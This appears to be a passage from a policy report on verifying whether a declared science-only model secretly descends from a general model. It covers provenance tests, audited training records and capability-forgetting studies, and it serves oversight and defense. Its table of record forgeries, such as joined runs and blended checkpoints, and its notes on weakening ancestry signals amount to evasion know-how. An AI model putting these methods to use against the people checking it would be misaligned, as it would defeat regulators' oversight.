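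The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.02 over 78,000 passages of 64 tokens, or about 5 million tokens, would arise by chance about once in 100 million tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two open model families, using 100,000 tokens of queries for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most once in 100 million tests.

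The signal was still clear in one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, though detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries. The test also suggests that Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a widely used model, was trained on the version of its dataset that still contained duplicates, contrary to its documentation.

The main obstacle is that few developers publish their training order. A developer can run the test on its own models, or let an outside checker run it by disclosing the order of a small part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles.

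#### Distinctive wrong answers

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to compare models' choices instead of their wording. It selects 40 questions from a pool of 3,000 on general knowledge. For each one, the suspected ancestor must choose the same wrong option by a clear margin, regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that option. The checker then asks the declared model each question with the options in four different orders, which takes only 160 short queries.

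In one example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B agreed with its parent on 39 of the 40 questions. Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues treat as unrelated, agreed with that parent on 10, the average expected from random guessing. Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma had an AUROC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Hu and colleagues take a similar approach with prompts, each constructed to make the suspected ancestor slightly more likely to output one random word than another. They tested about 700 fine-tuned or compressed versions of five models and report high detection rates with almost no false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues ran this method on their own benchmark, its AUROC was 0.516, hardly better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues think the output tests they compared do worse when the prompt format changes, because they prepared many of the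 tests with plain text and then ran them on chat models.

A checker therefore can't assume that a published error rate applies to a new kind of model. Hu and colleagues also found that most of the descendants they missed had lost a lot of general ability. Long training on protein data could have the same effect, so such a test may miss specialized models in particular.

#### Several ancestors at once

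Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed a test for models that may have several ancestors in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*. They give the declared model and a list of candidates the same 100,000 unfinished sentences and compare the next tokens they predict. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, they add it to the set of ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. They estimate the effect of chance by shuffling the scores among the candidates 1,000 times.

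When a list of 50 candidates contained two true ancestors, the resulting set included both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. The benchmark contained 455 language models, none larger than 3 billion parameters. The guarantee applies only to ancestors on the list.

### Telling copied weights from imitation

A student trained from random weights on a teacher's outputs never receives the teacher's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore call distillation "invisible to weight forensics by construction". Consistent with this, Ritch measured a median distance of 1.568 between four students and their teachers, the same as between unrelated models.

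| Test | Can it tell copied weights from imitation? |
|---|---|
| Spanner, MDIR and modelDNA | Yes. A match requires shared starting weights, and a student with its own random start shows none |
| Order of training data | Not established. A student might inherit a trace of its teacher's order |
| Stemma | No. Its benchmark counts distilled models as relatives |
| Model Provenance Set | No. It compares only outputs, which a close imitator can reproduce |

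In principle, a checker could combine weight and output tests. If a model's outputs closely match a general model's but its weights don't, it may have learned to imitate that model, or both may have trained on similar data.

Ritch's results show how hard it can be to identify a model's teacher from its outputs. PhyloLM, an output test that Ritch ran for comparison, clearly didn't pick out the teachers of seven students. The median distance between the students and their teachers was 0.99, while the models from which the students had started were slightly closer to the same teachers, at 0.80. With so few pairs, that difference means little. PhyloLM also rated independent models from the same company as more alike than independent models from different companies.

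Few tests are designed to find a teacher. Qiu and colleagues cite one, from a 2025 paper by Shi and others, that looks for distillation in open-weight models using the scores a model gives to possible outputs. A checker could also look for unusual knowledge. In 2024, critics of Llama3-V showed that it could read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, a skill that another model, MiniCPM, had gained in training. Llama3-V turned out to be largely a copy of MiniCPM. Training on MiniCPM's answers about the inscriptions might have passed on the same skill, so unusual knowledge could also reveal a teacher, but it wouldn't distinguish distillation from copying.

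It may be easier to test the student's training data than the finished student. A second test by Kuditipudi and colleagues estimates whether a particular model wrote a given text. They repeat the last part of that model's training with the data in a different order, then check whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained versions. With 640 tokens of text from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 1 in 700.

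A checker could apply this test to the captions and annotations in a data inventory. They would need the general model's training data and enough computing power to repeat part of its training, so in practice the test is limited to open models or those whose developers cooperate.

### Whether the tests work on scientific models

Most of these tests were built for language models, so they should be easiest to apply to scientific models that still read and write English, such as TxGemma, Google's drug-development model. A checker can ask such a model ordinary questions and compare its embeddings with those of a general model.

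Ancestry is harder to test in a protein model with a new vocabulary. MDIR's comparison of embeddings needs at least as many shared tokens as each embedding has numbers. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers per embedding, while a protein vocabulary may have only 20 amino acids. Spanner needs fewer tokens, and reducing the shared set to 64 lowered its AUROC by less than 0.003. But those 64 tokens were used the same way in every model. In a protein model, "A" stands for the amino acid alanine, so its embedding may have little to do with that of the English letter. Output tests that rely on English would not work.

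The checker can still compare the inner layers directly if their dimensions haven't changed. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does this for the attention weights, and the positions it samples don't depend on the vocabulary. It identified the correct parent for all 13 language models in its main test, with no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. But it returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, which its developers built from Mistral-7B, because the two models have different numbers of layers. Zhang and Goldstein's test showed that SOLAR contains Mistral's first 24 layers followed by its last 24. A checker who gets "no match" from a tool should therefore find out whether that tool could have detected a match between the two models.

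Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a method for image classifiers and image generators as well as language models. It takes the suspected parent's weights, w_P, the declared model's weights, w_C, and the random weights from which the parent started, w_0, and builds a third model:

w_Δ = w_0 + w_P − w_C

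This third model represents what changed between parent and child. The checker runs all three on sample inputs and converts their responses into lists of numbers. If the declared model came from the parent, its list plus the third model's should roughly equal the parent's. Shang and colleagues report reliable results for all three types of model. The method doesn't depend on language, which makes it promising for models trained on scientific data. However, the models need matching dimensions, and the parent's owner has to supply its initial weights.

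Before relying on any of these tests, an authority should try it on models from the same field whose ancestry is known. It could give a small general model a new vocabulary and train it further on protein sequences, train a second model on the same sequences from random weights, and check whether the test can distinguish the two. Developers who declare a general starting point could supply larger examples.

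All these methods also need a list of suspected ancestors. Bin Adil and Aamir's database covers 37 base models, while Hugging Face, the largest public collection, hosts nearly 3 million models. More important for large scientific runs, a company may have started from a general model it never released. The authority should therefore require developers to submit their unreleased general models for comparison, or at least samples of their weights taken under supervision. Bin Adil and Aamir's samples are only about 1.5 megabytes per model.

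Developers can also weaken many of these signals to hide an ancestor, so a negative result is less convincing if the developer has a motive to deceive.

### False alarms when most developers are honest

Even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose 1,000 developers declare science-only models and 50 of them conceal a general ancestor. The authority uses a test with Stemma's published error rates, which detects 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated ones. If the authority knows which ancestor to test for each model, it can expect to catch about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 10 of the 950 honest developers. But if it has to try 50 candidates for every model, an honest developer's chance of at least one false match rises to 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%, if the errors are independent.

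| | One candidate per model | 50 candidates per model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged among the 50 with a concealed ancestor | 44 | 46 |
| Flagged among the 950 honest models | About 10 | About 375 |
| Share of flagged models that are honest | 18% | 89% |

In tests by Qiu and colleagues, methods that examined candidates one at a time produced more false matches as the list grew, while their own method, which considers all the candidates together, remained fairly stable.

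The authority could set a stricter cutoff. To keep the overall rate of false alarms at 1% with 50 candidates, it would need a rate of 0.02% per comparison, or 1 in 5,000. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has only 672 unrelated pairs, too few to measure a rate that low. Bin Adil and Aamir's main test has 107, and with no false alarms among them, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

Tests that calculate a probability from a mathematical argument have a large advantage when there are many candidates. If the probability of a chance match with one candidate is 1 in 100 million, correcting for 50 candidates raises it to only 1 in 2 million. MDIR and the test based on training order can both produce results this strong if their assumptions hold.

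A correct match can also have an innocent explanation. Ritch checked 101 Hugging Face models against their listed parents and found two that appeared unrelated to the listed parent. Several others were much closer to a different model. For example, eight training runs listed as descendants of Qwen3-1.7B almost exactly matched the base version of that model instead. These could easily be clerical errors, so a match should lead to questions and further tests before anyone accuses the developer of lying.

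### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied it. Bin Adil and Aamir write that the analysis then disappeared from the web, and that the international press covered the dispute while no neutral party could repeat the calculations.

The group had calculated the standard deviation of the attention weights in each layer, which measures how widely the weights are spread. Plotted from the first layer to the last, these values form a curve for each model. The correlation between the Pangu and Qwen curves was 0.927. Unrelated models typically had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, so much of the similarity was not unusual, although 0.927 looks almost conclusive on its own. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued over the figure for days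 before anyone presented it alongside the range for unrelated models.

The result was still well above the usual range for unrelated models, and known relatives scored above 0.9, so it justified further investigation. However, the method reduces millions of weights in each layer to a single number, so each curve has only a few dozen points. Neighboring layers also tend to have similar values, and two smooth curves can correlate strongly for reasons other than ancestry, such as similar designs and training methods. Treating 0.927 as proof would require knowing how often independent models with similar designs exceed it. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including Pangu Pro MoE, and list its origin as unclear.

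An authority that relies on weight statistics should choose the test and cutoff before seeing the result, publish the result with the scores of unrelated models, and let the developer and an independent laboratory repeat the calculation. In a case like Pangu's, a complete training record would be more direct evidence than any correlation, because it would show which weights the run started from.

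## Check the training record

A training record consists of the data, code, settings and random seed used in a run, and the checkpoints saved during it. With a good record, a checker can trace the weights from their random initial values to the declared file, and repeat parts of the training to see whether they give the same result. The developer has to start keeping the record before the run, because nobody can recover discarded checkpoints from the finished weights.

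### From the seed to the declared file

Before training, the developer gives the authority cryptographic hashes of the data, code and seed, and so can't substitute other files later.

During training, the developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and lists the examples used between checkpoints. With training methods such as AdamW, each checkpoint has to hold both the weights and the running averages kept for every weight, because the next training step depends on both.

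Afterwards, the checker chooses some of the segments between checkpoints. For each segment, they load the checkpoint at the start, train on the listed examples and compare the result with the checkpoint at the end. They also confirm that the run's first checkpoint holds the random weights the seed produces and that its last checkpoint is the declared file.

The comparisons at the start and end of the training record matter most for a data-domain exemption. Re-running a segment shows only that one checkpoint follows from another. If a developer starts from a general model and trains it on proteins as declared, every segment will pass, and only the first checkpoint will reveal the general model. If the developer merges in another model after the run, every segment will still pass, and only comparing the last checkpoint with the declared file will reveal the merge.

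### Proof-of-learning and its chain of trust

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed this kind of record to settle disputes over who trained a model. A thief who copied the finished weights would not have the checkpoints that led to them. In their scheme, the developer encrypts, signs and timestamps the checkpoints, the order of the data, hashes of the data and the training settings. The checker then re-runs the segments where the weights changed most, because a forger's errors are easier to detect there.

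If the developer claims a random start, the checker tests whether each layer's initial values follow the distribution the developer named. If the run started from existing weights, the developer must also supply a record for the earlier run, and so on back to a random start. Jia and colleagues call this series of records a "chain of trust". Without the earlier records, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and describe the stolen weights as a lucky initialization.

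The chances of passing multiply along the chain. If an honest record passes 99% of the time, a chain of four honest records passes about 96% of the time.

A general starting model therefore passes proof-of-learning if it has its own valid training record. An authority checking an exemption could follow the same chain of records back to the general model and refuse the exemption.

### Proof-of-training-data and the seed

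*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapts proof-of-learning for regulators. It lists hidden pretrained weights among the things a checker may want to rule out, since a developer might use them to conceal data or compute. Its standard is also stricter, because proof-of-learning aims to stop forgeries that take less compute than honest training, and a developer evading a rule might be willing to use more.

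Their main addition is to calculate the seed from the training data:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_n) ∘ r)

Here d_1 to d_n are the training examples, H is a hash function, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a number the developer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. A public random number generator turns the seed s into the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one letter of one example changes the seed, all the initial weights and the whole order. So a developer can't swap in a more acceptable list of data after a run without the mismatch showing.

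Under this protocol, the checker rejects the record if the first checkpoint doesn't match the seed, so a record that starts from a general model's weights fails immediately. Developers may still train in stages, with a new seed for each new dataset. They could train on general data first and scientific data later, but the record would contain the general data.

The calculated seed also helps with the problem of a student and a general teacher sharing the same random start, described in the section on teachers. An existing general model would have started from different weights because its data were different, so the developer would have to train a new general model from the science model's seed to create a shared start.

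### Forged records

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, points out that a developer could train on a private dataset first and on the trust's data afterwards, which is the deception that matters most here. It proposes proof-of-learning as the remedy, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), from the same research group as the original scheme, had already shown ways to forge such proofs.

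Choi and colleagues designed their checks around the known attacks and added two of their own. Several checks use the fact that a language model predicts examples it has just trained on slightly better than other examples. The checker can measure this on a small sample, and so test every segment without re-running it.

| Forgery | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Picking "random" initial weights already close to the finished model | The weights don't match the seed calculated from the data |
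| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | One very large weight change, after which the model has no memory of earlier data |
| Blending checkpoints to spread that change over several segments | The blended checkpoints don't remember the examples they supposedly just saw |
| Training on extra, undeclared data | Re-running the segment gives different weights |
| Skipping declared data | Too many of the listed examples show no sign of memory |

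A developer who wanted to hide that its model started from a general one would probably join two training runs. It could show genuine random starting weights and early checkpoints from one run, then switch to another that began from the general model.

Choi and colleagues tested their checks mainly on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained in 18 segments on about 8.8 billion tokens. In one test, they added computer code equal to 5% of the data in a single segment. The memory test didn't detect the code because the checker had no list of the added examples to test. But the weights changed more than usual in that segment, and re-running it revealed the difference.

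Choi and colleagues don't claim that their checks prove a record is genuine. The checks can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or very small edits to the weights. A developer might also hide a large change by using a lower learning rate than it reported. These gaps are serious for someone looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger for forbidden behavior, but less so for a science exemption, because a model that really starts from random weights would need a great deal of general data to become a capable general model.

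The memory tests may be harder to apply to scientific models. The experiments used only language models, and Choi and colleagues say the tests may need changes for models that pass over a small dataset many times. TxGemma, the drug-development model described earlier, made 12 passes over its data.

### Re-running on different chips

Even an honest re-run usually gives slightly different weights. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. In an example from *Hawkeye* (2026), the same calculation produces 0 on Nvidia's L40S chip and 0.0020 on its A100.

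One solution is to fix the order of operations. *Verde* (2025) presents a software library that does this for common AI calculations, so that different chips give identical results and a checker can compare hashes. Another is to use the same type of chip. *EigenAI* (2026) reports tests of this for running a model, which is simpler than training one. Outputs were identical every time on different machines with the same type of chip, but never matched exactly between an A100 and an H100. A third is to reproduce the chip's rounding on an ordinary processor, as *Hawkeye* does, but this would be slow for anything but short samples.

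For runs that used none of these methods, the checker has to allow some error. *SciCheck* (2026) measures it as

e = |ŵ − w′| / |ŵ − w|

where w is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, w′ is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and ŵ is the checker's own result. If the re-run moves the weights a distance of 2 and ends 0.02 from the developer's checkpoint, the error is 0.01. To set the cutoff, the checker re-runs segments of a training run of their own that they know to be honest, takes the largest error and multiplies it by a safety margin. If the largest honest error were 0.01 and the margin 3, the checker would reject any record with a segment at 0.03 or above.

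*SciCheck* selects the segments using a random number that becomes public only after the developer has committed to the record. A developer who knew the selection in advance could falsify the other segments without being caught.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) applied a similar procedure to adapter fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, a general model. The record identified the exact release of the base model and of the dataset. After the record was sealed, ten training steps were drawn for checking. The first seven passed and the eighth failed. By then the checker had replayed 34 steps, including some repeats. The work needed about 77 gigabytes of chip memory, so a single H100 would be enough.

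### The cost of re-running 1%

The earlier example of training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. One percent of that is 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, using 8-bit arithmetic at half their maximum speed, take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. Re-running 1% would therefore take

(4.8 × 10^20 / 10^22) × 7.3 days ≈ 0.35 days

or about 8.4 hours. That is 135 chip-hours, which would cost about $400 at an assumed price of $3 each. If the original run used 16-bit arithmetic, the re-run would take about twice as long.

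Choi and colleagues estimate that the memory and data-order tests add only 1.3% to the training compute if the checker samples 1% of the examples, which here means another 11 hours on the same chips.

Storage may cost more than computing. With its two running averages, each weight takes up 12 bytes at 4 bytes per number, so one checkpoint of this model is 96 gigabytes and 1,000 of them are 96 terabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, storing them would cost about $1,900 a month. Saving checkpoints less often is cheaper, but it makes each segment longer, so the same 1% buys fewer independent checks:

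| Falsified part of the run | Chance of detection, 10 of 1,000 segments re-run | Chance of detection, 100 of 10,000 segments re-run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of segments | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% of segments | 10% | 64% |
| A single segment | 1% | 1% |

Re-running randomly chosen segments of training works well against a developer who mixed general text into the whole run, but it will almost always miss a single jump to a general model's weights. The checker should therefore measure the weight change in every segment, which takes only one subtraction per weight and a sum, and re-run the segments with the largest changes as well as a random sample.

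### Data that a general model wrote

A complete record can show that the developer trained on the declared files, but it can't show who wrote them. Captions written by a chatbot can be hashed like any other text, and re-running a training segment that contains them will reproduce the recorded result.

The record does help if the teacher took part in the run itself. To repeat a segment in which a general model supplied probabilities or scores, the checker needs that model or its saved outputs. The developer would have to hand them over or explain why the segment didn't reproduce. The calculated seed doesn't work for this kind of training because the student writes its own examples during the run, so nobody can hash them in advance. The same applies to reinforcement learning, which ether0's developers used to train their chemistry model on problems.

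Inspecting the data helps somewhat with text written beforehand. The checker can compare sequence files with the public databases they supposedly came from, ask for the source of everything else, and run the kind of authorship test described in the previous section on a sample of the prose.

Researchers have also tried to work out a model's training data from its weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, then selects passages from a large collection of text that would push the weights in the same direction. The researchers tried this on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. A new model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen this way sorted 80% of articles correctly, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data.

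The selected passages are useful substitutes for the training data, but they don't identify it. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they were hardly closer in meaning to the real data than random passages were. The method also needs the true starting weights, which a dishonest developer would conceal. Morris and colleagues tested it on runs with about 10,000 examples. It might suggest what kind of undeclared data a developer used between two genuine checkpoints, but it couldn't confirm an inventory of a trillion tokens.

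### What the MIRI draft would make developers disclose

Under the MIRI draft, a checker would have most of the materials for a training record for runs above 10^22 FLOP. But no single duty in the draft covers all three ways a model can inherit capability from a general model, which are starting weights, distillation and merging.

| Duty in Article IV | Starting weights | Teacher | Merge after the run |
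|---|---|---|---|
| Submit all training code | Shows whether the program loads a checkpoint, but not what the file contains | Shows a teacher that supplies probabilities or scores during the run | Nothing |
| Give access to all training data | Nothing | May reveal machine-written text, if an inspector recognizes it | Nothing |
| Estimate the run's total FLOP | Nothing, since the estimate leaves out earlier runs | Little | Nothing |
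| Admit inspectors to the training facility | They could record the hash of the weights before the first step | They could see whether another model is running | Nothing once they leave |
| Provide checkpoints on request | Reveals a general start, if the request includes the weights from before the first step | Little | Reveals a merge, if someone compares the final checkpoint with the released file |

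Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body ask for any further documents it wants, but it doesn't mention the seed or the initial weights. A drafter who adds a science exemption should name both. The draft's inspectors must be present to approve the run, so they can take the hash themselves, unlike a checker who receives a record months later. The version on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies also requires the code, supervised access to the data and checkpoints on request, but its training article doesn't require inspectors on site. Under that version, a run could begin before anyone outside the company had seen its starting weights.

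To protect confidentiality, the draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the facility, so they would have to re-run segments there. Choi and colleagues similarly suggest a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks.

### South Korea's from-scratch rule

South Korea has already had to decide whether models met a rule about starting weights. Its science ministry runs a contest to develop domestic general models, with a government budget that SemiAnalysis puts at about $350 million. The original plan was to narrow five teams to two by the end of 2026. The rule is meant to promote national independence, not safety, but enforcing it requires answering the same factual question as enforcing a science exemption.

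On January 1, 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the startup Psionic AI, alleged that one entry, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which keep signals within a steady range. Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, replied that these weights are alike in most language models. They usually start at 1 and stay positive, so unrelated lists of them point in similar directions. For example, (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.8, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Digital Today reported that Kim also said the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model.

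As well as citing statistics, Upstage showed its training logs and checkpoints on January 2 to about 70 people from industry and government, with around 2,000 more watching online. Ko apologized the next day for making the allegation before checking it further. The dispute had lasted three days. Huawei's Pangu model faced a similar accusation in 2025, but its origin remains unclear.

Neither outlet reports that anyone re-ran part of Upstage's training, so the session was a weaker check than the protocols above. A dishonest developer could prepare false logs. The ministry's evaluation later that month went further, with ten outside specialists reviewing the teams' technical reports and training logs. Upstage passed, and it also passed the second round in August, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

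Naver Cloud failed the January evaluation. Its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen in its encoder, the component that converts images or sound into numbers for the language model. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) explains that the license allowed this, but the ministry required newly initialized weights. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said a team could use an open model only if it proved it had worked to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data.

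The ruling decided the outcome. The Asia Business Daily reported that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. Naver argued that it had its own encoder, but it sent this explanation after the controversy began, when the evaluation was already under way. According to Digital Today, borrowing an encoder might be like borrowing eyes or ears, but critics said that taking its weights also meant taking another model's intelligence.

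News reports disagree on which Qwen release the encoder came from. The Investor names Qwen 2.5-VL 32B, while Digital Today gives the version as 2.4. A science exemption would raise the same question about borrowed components, and its text should answer it before anyone applies. The ministry's answer, that the rule covers every component, is safer for an exemption because an encoder can itself come from a large general model.

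### How often public models record a parent

A chain of trust requires a record for every ancestor, but most public models don't list any. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent in the "base_model" field, but Bin Adil and Aamir note that the field is optional and nobody verifies it.

*TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found information about the model's family in only 25.8% of them. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% lacked this information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) separately examined 1,922,385 models and found a named parent for 29.6% and a named training dataset for 7.1%. Some of the rest have no parent to name because their developers trained them from random weights, so these figures somewhat overstate how much information is missing.

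Ritch checked listed parent models and found that they were usually at least plausible. But *TensorDex* warns that users often copy these entries from other repositories or edit them so that they no longer show the true lineage.

Developers also have trouble tracing a model's ancestors. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of people who publish models and 31.4% of those who use them said they had been able to trace the lineage of a model they wanted to reuse. To verify a base model, they relied mainly on its description and its publisher's reputation, and seldom inspected it technically. An honest developer who starts from a model with an untraced lineage may therefore be unable to supply the earlier training records.

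## Measure what general capability remains

A developer who admits that a model started from a general one, or can't show that it didn't, may argue that the scientific training erased everything else. If that were true, the general starting model would matter much less. A checker can measure the finished model's general ability, but a low score could mean either that the ability is gone or that the weights still hold it and the model no longer uses it.

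### Lost and hidden abilities

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a severe loss of earlier abilities during new training. It happens because gradient descent reduces only the error on the current data. When a model trains on protein sequences, getting worse at English doesn't increase that error, so the updates can overwrite weights the model needs for English.

In *spurious forgetting*, the knowledge survives but the model stops producing it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, until it could recall every fact. They then trained it only on facts about new people, with answers that overlapped with those for group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined for good. The partial recovery happened even though the new training included no facts about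 group A.

Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to new answers that all lie in one part of the vocabulary. Training on these answers shifts the model's internal states for old questions in the same direction, toward that part. For example, a model might give the right city a score of 5, a wrong city 3 and every amino acid 1. If training on proteins adds 6 to every amino-acid score, the model will answer with an amino acid, though it still ranks the right city above the wrong one. When they subtracted the shared shift, the collapse disappeared. The slow decline at the end was a real loss, caused by an accumulation of small changes to individual facts.

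Training on protein sequences concentrates a model's answers even more, on about 20 amino acids, so it could hide a lot of the model's knowledge in this way. But these experiments tested only recall of facts, and skills such as programming may behave differently.

### Scores before and after scientific training

Several teams have tested general ability before and after scientific training. Wang and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter versions of TxGemma, their drug-development model, on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and mathematics. In *RumiFold* (2026), Lu, Bau and Jin taught Qwen3-8B to predict the shapes of proteins and answer questions about them, and included general conversations in the training to preserve its language skills. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2026), Liu, Shi and colleagues trained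 Qwen3.5-9B on 12,000 questions about the structures of 1,000 proteins. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) reports scores for Thoth, a model that writes laboratory protocols.

| Model | Training after the general start | General test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TxGemma, predictive | 67 billion tokens of drug-development data | MMLU | −21.8 |
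| TxGemma, conversational | The same number of tokens, 70% of them general | MMLU | −1.5 |
| RumiFold | Protein structure and function, plus general conversations | MMLU | −14.2 |
| RumiFold | The same | School mathematics | −21.1 |
| Thoth, one version | Scientific pretraining | College mathematics | −4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Questions about protein structure | Average of ten tests | +3.2 |

The conversational TxGemma scored 73.87%, close to the 75.38% of its base, Gemma-2-27B. This reveals little about science-only training, because most of the conversational version's later training data were general instructions. The predictive version is a better test because it had no such data. It scored 53.60%, compared with 25% for guessing. After a standard correction for guessing, the base scored about 67% and the predictive version 38%, so the predictive version kept more than half of the base's corrected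 score after 12 passes over purely therapeutic data.

RumiFold lost 14 to 21 points on four tests of general capability. But Lu and colleagues used adapters, so removing the adapters restores the original scores without retraining.

Liu and colleagues found that a scientific run can even improve general scores. The average over their ten tests rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, with gains on every test, including graph problems and spatial puzzles unrelated to proteins. Controls trained in the same question format on wrong or artificial answers gained at most 0.92 points. However, the run lasted only 375 steps. None of these results covers training on a trillion tokens of pure sequence, which might erase much more general capability.

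Averages can also hide losses, because a model may forget some answers while it learns others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They subtract the share expected from lucky guesses:

F_true = F − (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

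F is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, a_before and a_after are the model's accuracy before and after, and k is the number of answer options. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 75% to 55%, with 27% of the questions going from right to wrong and 7% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 20 points, but corrected forgetting is 27% − (0.25 / 3) × 0.45, or about 23%.

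Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 combinations of model and training method. General models that developers had trained further on large collections of code or mathematics showed low to moderate forgetting, and larger models forgot less. Some of this forgetting was probably a loss of access to knowledge the models still had. For example, a coding model might answer a question about a US president and then continue with computer code, which made its answer hard to extract. Including a few example questions in the prompt reduced this problem.

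### What makes a model forget more or less

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, carried out 1,500 training runs on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They measured how much worse each model became at predicting general text, and fitted this formula:

increase in error = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

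N is the number of parameters, D is the number of unique tokens in the new data, and p is the share of general data mixed in. The other letters are constants that depend on the field. For scientific papers from arXiv, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and B is 544. With these values, ten times as much new data doubles the first term. Going from the smallest model to the largest divides that term by about 13, and mixing in 1% general data divides it by about 4.

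The effect of that 1% matters when drafting a data test. If a rule allowed 1% unlisted data in a trillion-token run, a developer could include 10 billion tokens of general text, which might preserve much of a general ancestor's ability. The estimate is rough because Bethune and colleagues used at most 30 million tokens of new data.

A developer may be able to preserve general capability without a file of general text. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had models generate general text, then penalized any change in the models' predictions on that text during later training. This nearly eliminated forgetting when they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a language for designing computer chips. Because the original model serves as a teacher in this method, a checker should ask about generated text and penalty terms in the training code as well as outside data.

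How much a model forgets also depends on its spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained models of 6 million parameters on English and then on Spanish. A model that had been trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one that had been trained on 17,000 could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then needed more steps to learn the new task.

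Training with adapters does not guarantee that a model will still score well on its old tasks. In one experiment by Marek and colleagues, a model trained with adapters learned less mathematics and showed more forgetting on general text than one with all its weights trained. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports a trade-off between learning and forgetting across adapters with ranks from 1 to 64.

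### How quickly a missing ability returns

The clearest evidence on recovery comes from attempts to make general models safe by removing dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites many studies in which a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid such safeguards. At that paper's own batch size, 300 steps would be about 10 million tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats by filtering their training data. They removed documents that mentioned several terms linked to such threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from random weights on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. On unrelated topics, the models did about as well as one trained on unfiltered data. When further trained on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing topics,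 they remained resistant to acquiring the knowledge for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had suppressed it after training.

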